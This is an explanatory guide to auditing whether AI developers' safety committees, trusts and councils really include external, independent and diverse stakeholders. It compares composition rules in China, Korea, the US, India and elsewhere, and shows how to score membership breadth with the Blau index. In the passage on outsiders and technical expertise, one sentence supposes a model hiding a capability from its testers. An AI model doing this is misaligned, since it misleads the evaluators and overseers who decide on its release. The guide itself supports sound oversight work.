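# Verifying that an AI developer's safety governance reflects diverse external stakeholders

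## Safety governance bodies, and what external, diverse and open mean

A safety governance body is any board, committee, trust or council that decides, reviews or advises on an AI developer's safety matters, such as whether to release a model or which risks to test for first. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such bodies, and developers often say that these bodies bring in outside views or look after the public's interests. These are claims about stakeholders, meaning people or groups whom the developer's decisions can affect or who have a recognised interest in them. Stakeholders include users, workers whose jobs the technology changes, and people who have never used the product.

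Before opening any files, a regulator or auditor who wants to test the claim needs to know what the body can do and what the words in the claim mean. "External", "independent" and "diverse" sound similar, but a body can easily be one without being the others.

### The kinds of body

In an ordinary company, according to Anthropic's account of its own governance, the board of directors selects and oversees the chief executive and other leaders, while stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. The board can decide almost any safety question, but it mostly acts by choosing the people who make those decisions.

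A board safety committee is a small group of directors that oversees safety. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had four members in November 2025 and can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the Foundation also appoints every director of the commercial arm and can replace them at any time.

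A trust that appoints directors influences releases indirectly, by choosing who sits on the board that rules on them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock for this purpose, and by October 2026 it had the power to appoint a majority of the board, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports.

A company can ignore an advisory council's recommendations. Google's short-lived external advisory council had eight members and planned four meetings a year and a report on its discussions (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*).

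An ethics review committee examines individual models, projects or publications before release, much as university boards review experiments on human subjects. Depending on its rules, it can approve them, ask for changes or refuse. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, an internal body, oversees the company's human rights policy and played a part in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

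The last type is the separate oversight board, a body outside the company that can bind it by contract. Meta's Oversight Board is the standard example. Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), its rulings on whether a given post stays on Facebook or Instagram bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law, while its policy opinions are advisory. The board deals with online content, not the safety of AI models, but its published rules still make it a useful worked example. Some of its members think it could guide generative AI firms too, though this would require changes to its legal documents, according to Quartz (2026).

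A press release may use "outside oversight" for two very different roles: a seat on a committee that can stop a release, and a seat on a council that writes a report.

### Five words that come apart

An external member is someone the developer does not employ. This is the easiest property to check and the weakest. An independent member is someone whose income, appointment and removal do not depend on the developer or its executives. A professor whose laboratory depends on a grant from the developer is external but not independent, as is an unpaid adviser whom the chief executive can dismiss at will.

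Both properties hold only as of a given date. Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee of its trust in January 2026 and stepped down the same year to become the company's Chief Global Affairs Officer. An auditor's record from January that correctly listed him as external would have been out of date within the year.

Former employees of developers also join the bodies that oversee them. From 2017 to 2021, Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that he was joining its board and its safety committee. Past employment does not by itself rule out independence as defined here, but it gives an auditor reason to ask, for instance, whether he still holds shares and who can remove him. Anthropic had earlier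 named him one of the first five trustees of its own trust, which suggests that developers consider a small pool of people for these seats.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes how four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The assessors are external by definition, but the protocols still provide for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, so OpenAI treats being external and being free of conflicts as separate properties. These organisations check the developer's work and don't sit on a governance body, but the same precautions make sense for people who do.

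"Diverse" describes a group rather than an individual, and it means little until someone specifies in what respect. Five computer scientists may each pass every test of independence, but they all share a profession. The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) define diversity by geography. Membership should cover seven world regions, from the United States and Canada to Asia Pacific and Oceania, and the board has at most six months to fill a gap. Compliance with this rule can be checked, but the rule doesn't ensure diversity in other respects, since seven media lawyers, one from each region, could satisfy it.

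For claims about stakeholders, diversity means differences in interest category, which is the group a member is counted under, such as industry, academia, labour, civil society or users. Breadth is the number of interest categories a body includes and how evenly its seats are spread across them. A council of nine people from nine countries who all work for technology companies covers only one category.

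"Representative" is a stronger word than "diverse", and developers should use it more sparingly. A member represents a group if the group has some hold on that member, because it chose them or can replace them. A union's nominee represents the union. A trade unionist whom the company picked for her knowledge of labour does not, even if she would vote the same way on everything. (Statisticians call a sample representative when it mirrors a population. That is a different claim and needs different evidence.)

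A body is "open" to outside input if non-members can raise matters with it and receive a reasoned answer. Openness does not depend on how broad the membership is. A court with only three judges has a narrow membership, but anyone with a case can file it. The Oversight Board is partly open. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the board for a review, and it publishes its reasoning in each case it decides. But it chooses its cases, and users whose requests it doesn't select are not entitled to that kind of explanation.

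### Where breadth enters the design

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making, and resources. They wrote for companies that want to reduce risk, and breadth is only one of their concerns, but an auditor can use the list to decide where to look for it.

Membership is the obvious place to look for diversity. It covers how people join and leave, how many seats there are, what backgrounds the members have, how much time they give and whether they are paid. The number of seats limits how many interests a body can represent. A committee of four can cover at most four interest categories if each member counts under one, while the boards that Schuett and colleagues list have between seven and 22 members. Pay matters more than it seems to, because an unpaid seat favours people whose employers cover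 their time, and those employers tend to be universities and companies rather than tenants' groups. Axon, the company that makes Taser weapons, paid the members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended.

A governance body's legal structure can determine whether it has external members before anyone is appointed. An internal board, as Schuett and colleagues define it, consists of employees, so it has no external members. However, it has better access to information, because employees know whom to ask.

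The remaining choices, which concern responsibilities, decision-making and resources, determine whether a diverse membership makes any difference, though they have little effect on who the members are. Schuett and colleagues think diverse perspectives matter most where a board helps to assess risks. A company can seat people without giving them a vote, or set the quorum (the number who must be present) so high that the body seldom acts. Management can also supply information late or bury the important part in a long document, and a board with no budget for outside experts can do little to compensate.

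### Why have outsiders, and why not

Schuett and colleagues point out that AI companies are often detached from the people their systems affect most, and they expect a diverse board to be more likely to spot unprecedented risks. This is plausible, but they don't measure the effect. The opposing concern is that diversity could dilute expertise, because few people can judge a technical safety case and each seat given to someone else leaves one fewer for someone who can.

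The worry is serious for some risks and minor for others. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's committee, told the Associated Press that its remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which Fortune describes as ranging from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health. A psychiatrist is better qualified than a computer scientist to judge harm to mental health. A body can also get technical knowledge from non-members. Microsoft's AETHER committee, which advises the company's leadership on AI, regularly invites engineers to its working groups. Neither point helps much when the question is whether a model is hiding a capability from its testers and the members cannot follow an outside expert's answer. That seems a good reason to reserve some seats for technical experts, but not all of them.

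Another argument is fairness to the people who bear the harm, and Anthropic makes it in economic terms. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly and can bargain over how its conduct affects them. The general public has no contract with the company and cannot charge it for harm. Economists call such harms externalities, and Anthropic expects those of AI to be unusually large. It adds that its legal form, the public benefit corporation, lets directors weigh the public's interests but does not make them answerable to the public.

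Outside members may have no mandate to represent anyone. Nobody elected the head of a digital rights charity to speak for users, and people within "civil society" disagree about many things. Anthropic's trust has the same problem, since the company's board chose the first trustees and the trustees choose their successors. An outside member can still bring knowledge of a group's situation without claiming to speak for it, and openness lets people speak for themselves. A developer cannot fairly describe members it chose itself as the public's delegates. If it wants to call them "representative", it can let unions, patient groups or consumer bodies fill the seats.

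The third argument is about conflicts of interest. Stockholders elect the directors and often pay them in shares, and employees on an internal board risk their careers if they call for a costly delay. Outsiders are freer to object. But this is strictly an argument for independence. Breadth helps only because independent people have interests too. Five independent computer scientists may all want research funding or access to the developer's models, and a body with members from different categories makes it harder for any one such interest to prevail unopposed.

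Developers object that outsiders cause delay and leaks. Anthropic suggests that a young company often works best with "streamlined governance and not too many stakeholders". It adds in the same passage that checks and balances become more critical as a company matures and affects society more, so by Anthropic's own reasoning this excuse eventually stops applying. Delay also depends partly on how a body's rules are written. The Oversight Board, for example, can convene a remote meeting on two days' notice, or less in an imminent emergency.

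Leaks are a harder problem, because a single one can do lasting damage, and a company can punish a leak under a confidentiality clause but can't undo it. However, employees hold the same secrets. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source of a leak, and said the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to work as they used to, which had included drawing on independent safety organisations. This is one side of a dispute, but if they are right about the effect, a company that shuts outsiders out for fear of leaks also loses help that its own safety staff rely on.

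### Composition, process and influence

Evidence about a safety governance body comes at three levels. Composition covers the members' names, employers, interest categories, financial ties and dates of service. Process is what the members and the public can do and what they actually do, which an auditor can read from meeting notices, circulated papers, attendance, votes and minutes. Influence is whether outside input changed a decision. The evidence for influence is a decision trail, meaning the records that link a piece of input to the decision it did or did not change.

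Composition is the easiest to prove, and developers like to publicise it, but it does not prove process, because a company can appoint a broad body and then never consult it. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. A membership list from the week before would not have revealed the problem. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, calls his own appointment neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asks the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

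Good process does not prove influence either. Suppose a committee has four employees and three external members and decides by simple majority. Even if the minutes show that the external members received every paper, attended every meeting and spoke for as long as they liked, they will lose every contested vote if the four employees vote together.

People without a seat on a governance body can still change a decision, so evidence of their influence does not show who is on the body. When Meta, then called Facebook, was planning the Oversight Board, it consulted the public and published a chart of what it did with the comments. People had objected to the company holding the power to remove board members, and Facebook (2019) reports that the updated charter confirmed that a trust would hold this power. The chart includes what a decision trail needs, which is an objection, a clause and a stated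 link between them, but it is the company's own account.

Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, tracks what became of 326 recommendations to which the company had responded by December 2025. A response can be a refusal, so the total doesn't measure the board's influence. Even a recommendation that Meta carried out shows influence only if Meta would otherwise have acted differently. To establish that, an auditor needs records of what Meta intended before it received the recommendation.

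## Rules on who must sit on a review body

An auditor can learn little from a membership list without a standard to compare it with. Composition rules provide one, and they come in three types. A minimum-seat rule requires at least a stated number of members of a given kind. A balance rule requires a fair spread of viewpoints without fixing numbers. A dominance cap sets a limit on the share of seats any one interest category can hold.

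Few of these rules apply to AI developers, with China as the main exception. Legislators wrote most of them for hospitals, universities and government committees, and standards bodies wrote others for themselves. Auditors can still use the rules that don't apply as benchmarks, as long as they make clear that the developer had no duty to comply.

### China: seven members, some of them from outside

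In September 2023 China's Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies drew up measures on the ethics review of research, which took effect that December. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the final text as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The measures apply to "work units" (employing organisations), expressly including companies. A work unit in a field such as medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive" ethical areas. The measures don't define "sensitive", so an inspector and a company may disagree about whether the company needs a committee.

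Article 7 requires a committee to have at least seven members, including technical experts in the relevant field, people with a background in ethics, law or a similar field, members of different genders, and members from other work units. Committees in ethnic minority areas also need members who know local conditions. Terms last up to five years, and members can serve again.

Most of these requirements are easy to check. The membership list and the members' employment records show how many members there are, whether they include both men and women, and who works elsewhere. The required number of outside members is less clear. The English translation has "members" from other work units in the plural, but Chinese nouns don't mark number and Article 7 gives no figure, so a company could reasonably argue that one is enough. Article 7 also doesn't require outside members to be independent of the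 company, so they could work for a sister company, a supplier, or a university laboratory that the company funds. Separate provisions on conflicts of interest require members to recuse themselves, but recusal suits a stake in one project better than ongoing dependence on the company.

The smallest compliant committee might consist of five company engineers, the in-house lawyer and an ethicist from a nearby university, provided they are not all of one sex. It would have no members from labour or civil society, and none representing the people who use the product. Apart from the provision for minority areas, Article 7 classifies members by profession, sex and employer, and has no category for affected groups.

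Article 14 applies the composition rule to meetings as well. At least five members must attend, including members from the different categories in Article 7, so an inspector should compare the attendance sheets with the membership list. A decision needs the votes of two-thirds of those present. At a meeting of five, that means four votes, so it takes two outsiders to block a project. If all seven members attend, five votes are enough, so it takes three.

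Low-risk projects, minor changes and routine follow-ups can skip the full meeting. The chair picks at least two members to handle them, and both can be employees. If they have doubts or disagree, the project goes to a full meeting, but two colleagues may rarely disagree. An inspector should count how many projects took each route to find out how much the outside member's seat matters.

The measures also require a work unit to register its committee's composition, charter and working rules on a national platform within 30 days of setting up the committee, update the entry when something changes, and report on the committee's work by the end of March each year. A regulator can therefore compare the registered list with the people who attended. The measures are vaguer about penalties. They list offences such as forging documents or starting a project without approval, but a badly composed committee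 falls only under the catch-all for other violations. They set no fines of their own and refer to other laws instead.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments then adopted rules specific to AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes an unofficial translation of the final text, dates their release to 3 April. The rules took effect on release.

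Article 10 of the new measures applies Articles 5 to 8 of the 2023 measures to AI ethics committees, so these committees must also have at least seven members, a mix of genders and outside members. It also requires them to include experts in AI technology, applications, ethics, law and other fields. This added requirement concerns expertise, so either a nurse who uses diagnostic software or the product manager who sells it might qualify as an expert in applications.

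The new quorum rule doesn't make clear whether outside members must attend. It requires five members to be present, including members from the different categories "specified in Article 10". The categories that Article 10 spells out are all professional, and outside members appear only in the older article that it incorporates. A company could therefore argue that five of its own employees, with the right mix of professions, can hold a valid meeting. The incorporated categories probably count too, since otherwise the AI rules would be laxer than the general ones they build on.

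A company may also have no committee. Geopolitechs describes the duty to set one up as covering every company engaged in AI development, but Article 9 ties it to the 2023 measures, which set narrower conditions. If a company has no committee, or its committee isn't capable of the review, it sends its projects to a "service center", an outside organisation that reviews them on commission and answers to local or national authorities. This moves the review outside the company, which adding one outside member to a committee can't do. However, a service centre is only required to have full-time staff capable of the work, and it "may" follow the committee rules on meetings but doesn't have to. An audit of a developer that uses a service centre should therefore look at the centre's reviewers, because Article 10 doesn't clearly cover them.

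For a short list of activities, such as building models that can influence public opinion, a government department convenes a panel for a second review after the committee approves the project. The panel has at least five technical experts, plus experts in fields such as ethics and law. Members of the original committee can't sit on it. This separation is stricter than anything in Article 10, but officials choose the outsiders. A project can skip the second review if it already goes through another approval or registration process that covers ethics.

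### South Korea: a committee that developers may set up

South Korea's AI Basic Act provides for ethics committees but doesn't require them. Article 28 of the current version, Act No. 21311 of 20 January 2026, is titled "Establishment of private-sector self-regulatory AI ethics committees" (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* says the act "allows" AI businesses, universities and research institutions to create these committees. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), which introduces a translation of the original act, uses the word "encourages" instead. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, confirms that Korean law does not generally require a dedicated AI committee.

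An Article 28 committee is voluntary, and this matters more than any detail of its composition. The conditions on a committee apply only to developers that choose to have one, and a developer that dislikes them can go without. An auditor can ask whether a committee exists, who is on it and what its charter provides. If there is none, the auditor can report a gap but not a breach.

The committees exist to help organisations comply with national AI ethics principles, which are also non-binding. The government announced a set of these principles in August 2026, based on human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity. Experts quoted in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) regarded them as a broad declaration of values. The government plans to add case-based guidance and checklists for particular sectors, which might eventually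 give committees something more specific to apply.

Korea does require boards for research on human subjects. Under its bioethics law, each board needs at least five members, not all of one sex, including at least one from outside the institution. A developer of medical AI may therefore be bound by a composition rule even if it has no Article 28 committee. But a research board looks at a narrower set of problems. In *헬스케어 생성형 인공지능 연구에 대한 기관생명윤리위원회의 역할과 생명윤리법 개정 방향*, an article on research ethics boards and generative AI in healthcare, Kim (2025) argues that even when these boards review a project, they don't easily get to consider harms outside traditional clinical research, such as damage to trust in doctors and worsening social inequality. An auditor shouldn't treat a research board as proof that outsiders review a developer's safety decisions in general.

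### Research ethics boards, the older model

Much of this follows a pattern from American research ethics. The federal regulation 45 CFR 46.107 sets the membership of institutional review boards, which examine research on human subjects that the US government funds or conducts. Each board must have at least five members, including at least one whose concerns are mainly scientific, at least one whose concerns are mainly nonscientific, and at least one who has no other affiliation with the institution and no immediate family member who is affiliated with it.

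The family clause excludes relatives of people affiliated with the institution, which China's Article 7 does not, and "affiliated" covers more people than "employed". But one person can fill two of these roles. A hospital can meet all the numerical requirements with four of its own scientists and a retired schoolteacher from the neighbourhood, who counts as both the nonscientist and the outsider.

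The regulation also requires the board's members to be diverse enough, in race, gender, cultural background and other respects, to promote respect for its advice. This requirement is softer, because an inspector can ask how the institution considered diversity but has no number to check it against. An older version was easier to check in one respect, because it barred boards made up entirely of one profession and told institutions to make every nondiscriminatory effort to avoid boards of only men or only women. A revision published in 2017 dropped both provisions and kept the general language on diversity.

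Attendance rules further weaken the unaffiliated member's role. A valid meeting needs a majority of the members, including at least one nonscientist, but the unaffiliated member doesn't have to be there. On a board of five, three members can meet and two of them can approve a study. Institutions must keep a list of members with their qualifications and relationship to the institution, and minutes that show attendance and vote counts, which together show when the unaffiliated member was absent. The same records would be useful for auditing an AI developer.

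A minimum-seat rule can be far more demanding, as India's is for drug trials. Under the New Drugs and Clinical Trials Rules of 2019, an ethics committee needs at least seven members, including a lay person, a woman, a legal expert and an independent member from a related field, such as a social scientist or someone from a voluntary organisation. At least half the members, including the chair, must have no affiliation with the institution. The rules don't cover AI developers, but these committees approve trials of new medicines, which counters the objection that a committee with many outsiders can't do technical work.

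The American and Indian rules are binding because breaking them can block research. A US institution that ignores the membership rule risks losing its approval for federally supported research, and a drug trial in India can't start without a registered committee's consent. A developer that tests a chatbot on its own users with its own money will usually face neither constraint.

### What counts as fairly balanced

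Minimum-seat rules can't guarantee breadth, because a body can fill the required seats and give all the rest to one group. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 instead requires committees that advise the president or federal agencies to be "fairly balanced" in the viewpoints represented and in relation to the committee's functions. It doesn't list the viewpoints or set numbers of seats. The act also requires safeguards against undue influence by special interests and by whoever makes the appointments.

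Judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce a requirement that committees be balanced. In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (1989), consumer groups complained that a committee on food safety had members from the food industry but no consumer advocates. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against them 2–1, although two of the three judges thought courts could enforce the requirement. Judge Friedman thought the committee was balanced enough, because its work was technical and didn't call for a consumer representative. Judge Silberman thought the requirement was too vague for a court to apply. Judge Edwards, who dissented, thought a court could apply it and that the committee did not meet it.

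Later courts have also disagreed. The Fifth Circuit, in *Cargill v. United States* (1999), reviewed the balance of a scientific panel and found it adequate. The Ninth Circuit, in *Center for Policy Analysis on Trade and Health v. Office of the US Trade Representative* (2008), refused to review a trade committee's balance because it found no meaningful standard to apply.

*NAACP Legal Defense Fund v. Barr* (2020) was an easier case. The Justice Department had set up a presidential commission on policing whose 18 members were all current or former law enforcement officials. A federal district court in Washington held that the commission broke the balance rule and other parts of the act, and ordered it to stop work until it complied. The court later let the government publish the commission's report if the report carried a notice of the violation.

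These cases suggest that a balance rule works best against a body that leaves out one side entirely. If the commission had included two civil rights lawyers, the plaintiffs would have had to argue about how many is enough, which is much harder. The committee's job also matters a lot, because a food safety panel could defend a membership of specialists by pointing to its technical work, while a commission on policing in general couldn't.

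An auditor of an AI developer should therefore read a body's remit before its membership list. A group that only checks cybersecurity tests can reasonably consist of security experts. OpenAI's safety committee has a far wider remit, so a purely technical membership would be harder to defend. The same reasoning applies even though the Advisory Committee Act doesn't cover either body.

Federal agencies that set up an advisory committee at their own discretion must prepare a membership balance plan, which describes the viewpoints the committee needs and how the agency will find people who hold them. A developer that calls its council balanced could write the same kind of plan before it picks the members. An auditor could then check the council against the developer's stated aims instead of having to decide what balance means.

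### Caps on any one interest

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write voluntary US standards. Its *Essential Requirements* include the best-known cap on how many seats one interest category can hold. No category should hold more than one-third of the seats on a group that votes on safety standards, or a majority of the seats on any other group.

The limit of one third per category is stricter than it looks, especially for small bodies. A safety group of twelve can have at most four members from any one category, so it needs at least three categories. A group of seven can have at most two (a third of seven is 2.33), so it needs at least four categories. On a committee of four, like OpenAI's, every member would have to come from a different category. The smallest committee allowed by Chinese law, with six company employees among its seven members,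 would have 86% of its seats in one category.

Unlike a minimum-seat rule, the cap limits how much of the body one group can fill. An inspector can apply it by counting members, without judging whether the result is fair. It is probably the best standard to borrow for a developer that claims to include diverse stakeholders. ANSI chose the lower limit specifically for safety.

Whether a council is balanced then depends on how its categories are defined. Suppose a council of nine has three members each from AI laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers. No category exceeds a third if these count as separate categories, but one category holds every seat if they all count as industry. ANSI partly addresses this by requiring an organisation to define its categories clearly, cover all the parties that a standard materially affects, and supply the definitions on request. The organisation must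 also consider at least producers, users and a general-interest category. An auditor should ask for the definitions and then recount with related categories merged. If the result changes from a pass to a fail, the audit should report both figures.

The cap is also flexible. ANSI presents the one-third and majority limits as the historical criteria for balance, and it can approve a different formula. A group that falls short has to reach out to missing interests, but it doesn't automatically have to stop work. An organisation need not test for dominance unless an affected party claims in writing that someone dominated the process. Relying on complaints makes sense in standards-writing, where rival companies watch each other closely and have reason to complain. People affected by an AI developer's decisions may not know that a safety council exists, so an auditor who borrows the cap should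 apply it at every review rather than wait for a complaint.

### What AI laws and standards require of developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, its internal governance practices and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require developers to have a safety committee or to include outsiders on any committee they do have.

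The law could still help an auditor. A developer must comply with its own published framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. If the framework promises that external members sit on the safety committee, the state's attorney general can enforce that promise, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can avoid this risk by leaving the promise out. An auditor should compare the framework with the developer's press releases and blog posts, since a claim about outside involvement carries less legal weight under this law if it appears only in publicity.

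SB 53 specifies who must sit on a public body, a state consortium that is to plan a public computing cluster. Its 14 members must include four from universities and national laboratories, three from labour organisations, three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates, and four technical experts. California's legislators evidently chose not to apply such a rule to developers. The EU's AI Act likewise requires the advisory forum that assists the European Commission to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and it names industry, start-ups, civil society and academia among the forum's members. It has no similar requirement for the boards of the companies it regulates.

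New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it too relies on published safety frameworks and incident reporting. It has no rule on who sits on a developer's governance body, so, as with California's law, verification means reading what the developer has promised and checking whether it has done it.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to assign clear responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. One way to do this is to give oversight to a committee of the supervisory board or to "another suitable independent body", such as a council. An auditor can check that the assignment exists in writing and that the committee meets. But a committee of existing directors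 would satisfy the code, which sets no quota for outsiders or representatives of different interests.

The code has two other routes for outside input. Signatories must often have independent external evaluators test their most capable models, though there are exceptions. The code also lists consulting communities, including vulnerable groups, as one way a developer can gather information about risks. Neither route puts anyone on a governance body, so a developer that relies on them should describe them as testing and consultation.

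ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is also voluntary, although companies can pay an outside firm to certify them against it. An organisation must identify its "interested parties" (roughly, its stakeholders) and decide which of their requirements it will address. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, assign roles, and have top management review the whole arrangement. The guidance in the standard's annex suggests that companies consider diverse expertise when staffing AI projects. A certificate therefore shows that an auditor found a process for considering outside interests, but a developer overclaims if it presents the certificate as evidence that people with those interests hold seats on a review body.

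The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, comes closest to an expectation of diversity. Under its subcategory Govern 3.1, decisions about AI risk should be informed by a "diverse team", for example in demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds. There is no threshold, and a team made up entirely of employees can qualify. Govern 5.1 calls for policies to collect and use feedback from people "external to the team" that built or deployed the system. These people can still work for the company, as an in-house lawyer does, so an auditor checking a claim of compliance with Govern 5.1 should ask for the names and employers of those who gave feedback.

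The framework has become politically contested. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change. The 2023 edition, version 1.0, keeps its wording until NIST replaces it. The heading of Govern 3 refers to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, so the instruction covers it. The instruction may also cover the "diverse team" in Govern 3.1, depending on how broadly NIST reads it, because that provision lists disciplines and expertise alongside demographics. Govern 5 doesn't use the disputed terms, so it is more likely to be kept. A developer that claims to follow the framework should state which version it means.

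None of these five laws and standards requires a developer to put an external member on its safety governance body or to divide the seats among interest categories. A developer can comply with all of them while its own executives make every safety decision. Of the rules compared below, only China's specifically require AI companies to include outsiders, and the number required is uncertain.

### The rules compared

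| Rule | Type | Threshold | Legal force | Method of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 ethics review measures, Article 7 | Minimum seats | Seven members; different genders; outside members, number not stated | Binding on work units that must have a committee | Compare the registered list with employment records and attendance |
| China's 2026 AI measures, Article 10 | Minimum seats | As above, plus experts in AI technology, applications, ethics and law | Binding, but a service centre can do the review instead | As above; also examine the service centre's reviewers |
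| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 28 | Voluntary committee | No duty to have a committee | Permissive | Ask whether a committee exists, then read its charter and list |
| US research ethics boards, 45 CFR 46.107 | Minimum seats, with a general diversity clause | Five members; one scientist, one nonscientist, one unaffiliated | Binding for federally supported research on humans | Inspect the membership list and minutes |
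| India's 2019 clinical trial rules | Minimum seats | Seven members; at least half unaffiliated; outside chair | Binding for drug trials | Inspect the registration file and members' affiliations |
| US Federal Advisory Committee Act | Balance | "Fairly balanced" viewpoints, suited to the committee's function | Binding on federal agencies; courts disagree on whether they can enforce it | Compare the remit and balance plan with the members |
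| ANSI *Essential Requirements* | Dominance cap | One-third per category for safety standards; no majority for others | Condition of private accreditation, with exceptions | Count seats by category, then recount with related categories merged |
| California's SB 53 | Governance disclosure | No composition threshold | Binding on large frontier developers | Compare the published framework with practice |
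| New York's RAISE Act | Governance disclosure | No composition threshold | Binding from January 2027 | Compare the published framework with practice |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Assignment of responsibility | No composition threshold | Voluntary route to showing compliance with the AI Act | Read the written assignment and the committee's records |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management process | No composition threshold | Voluntary; companies can seek certification | Read the list of interested parties and the management reviews |
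| NIST framework, Govern 3 and 5 | Diversity and feedback guidance | "Diverse team"; feedback from outside the team; no numbers | Voluntary | Ask for team details and the employers of those who gave feedback |

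## Measuring how broad a membership is

Few of the rules above quantify breadth, so an auditor usually has to measure it. The auditor lists the groups that the developer's decisions affect, assigns each member to an interest category, computes a score, and interprets it. Computing the score takes minutes. Most disagreements are about the list and the categories, and most mistakes come from overinterpreting the score.

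### List the groups, then look at the members

The list of stakeholder groups should come from the body's remit, because an auditor who starts from the current membership may overlook groups that are not represented. For a committee that decides whether to release a general-purpose chatbot, a reasonable list might have eight entries: the developer's staff, its investors, business customers, individual users, workers whose jobs the product changes, academic researchers, civil society groups, and people who never use the product but could be harmed by it, for instance when a fraudster uses it against them.

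The auditor will find other entries in complaints, incident reports and the developer's own risk assessments. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should already have a list of interested parties, and any group on it that is missing from the auditor's categories needs an explanation. The auditor should date and finalize the list of categories before computing anything, because an awkward category is tempting to drop once the score is known.

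Members with one job and one obvious stake are easy to assign to a stakeholder group. The auditor needs a rule for the others, such as counting them under whoever provides most of their income, and should apply it to every member.

### Two sets of terms

"Diversity" covers several properties, and the two best-known attempts to separate them define one term in conflicting ways. *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) finds three properties in fields from ecology to energy policy. Variety is the number of categories. Balance is how evenly the members are spread across them. Disparity is how different the categories are from each other. A habitat with twenty species of beetle has more variety than one with a dozen species of insects, reptiles and mammals, but Stirling considers the beetle habitat less diverse because beetles are so alike.

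Harrison and Klein (2007), in *What's the Difference?*, divide diversity in organisational teams into separation, variety and disparity, and illustrate each with an eight-person team that studies hospital patients. Separation is difference in opinion, and it peaks when half the team reveres a research method and the other half despises it. Variety is difference in knowledge, and it peaks when all eight members come from different professions. Disparity is inequality in something people want, such as pay, status or authority, and it peaks when one eminent professor works with seven novices.

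So disparity is a good sign as Stirling uses the term and usually a warning as Harrison and Klein use it. If an audit report finds "high disparity" on a safety committee, that could mean that its members come from very different backgrounds or that the chair holds most of the power.

Breadth, as defined earlier, combines Stirling's variety and balance, and it corresponds to what Harrison and Klein call variety. They insist that each type of diversity needs its own measure: the standard deviation for separation, the Blau index for variety, and the coefficient of variation or the Gini coefficient for disparity. Suppose nine members each come from a different interest category, but one controls the body's whole budget. The Blau index for interest categories is as high as nine seats allow, and so is the Gini coefficient for control of the budget. Both results are correct, but an auditor who reported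 only the Blau index would leave out the fact that one member controls all the money.

### Computing the score

The Blau index is the chance that two members drawn at random belong to different categories, if the first name goes back into the hat before the second draw. Let p be a category's share of the seats. Squaring p gives the chance of drawing that category twice. Adding the squares for all the categories gives the chance that both draws match, and subtracting this from one gives the index:

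Blau index = 1 − Σp²

A body with only one category scores 0. With k categories, the maximum is 1 − 1/k, when every category has the same number of seats. That is 0.5 for two categories and 0.8 for five. Economists call Σp² the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and US regulators use it to judge how much a few firms dominate a market.

The effective number of categories, 1/Σp², is the number of equally sized categories that would produce the same score. This makes it easier to interpret than a probability.

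Two hypothetical boards each have nine members drawn from three categories. The first has three members from each category, so every share is 3/9. The squared shares add up to 1/3, which gives a Blau index of 0.667 and 3 effective categories. The second has seven members from one category and one from each of the other two. Its squared shares add up to 51/81, which gives a Blau index of 0.370 and 1.59 effective categories, little more than half as many as the first board.

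The last board has five insiders, who all work for the developer, and four outsiders from four different categories. The squared shares add up to 29/81, so the Blau index is 0.642 and the effective number is 2.79.

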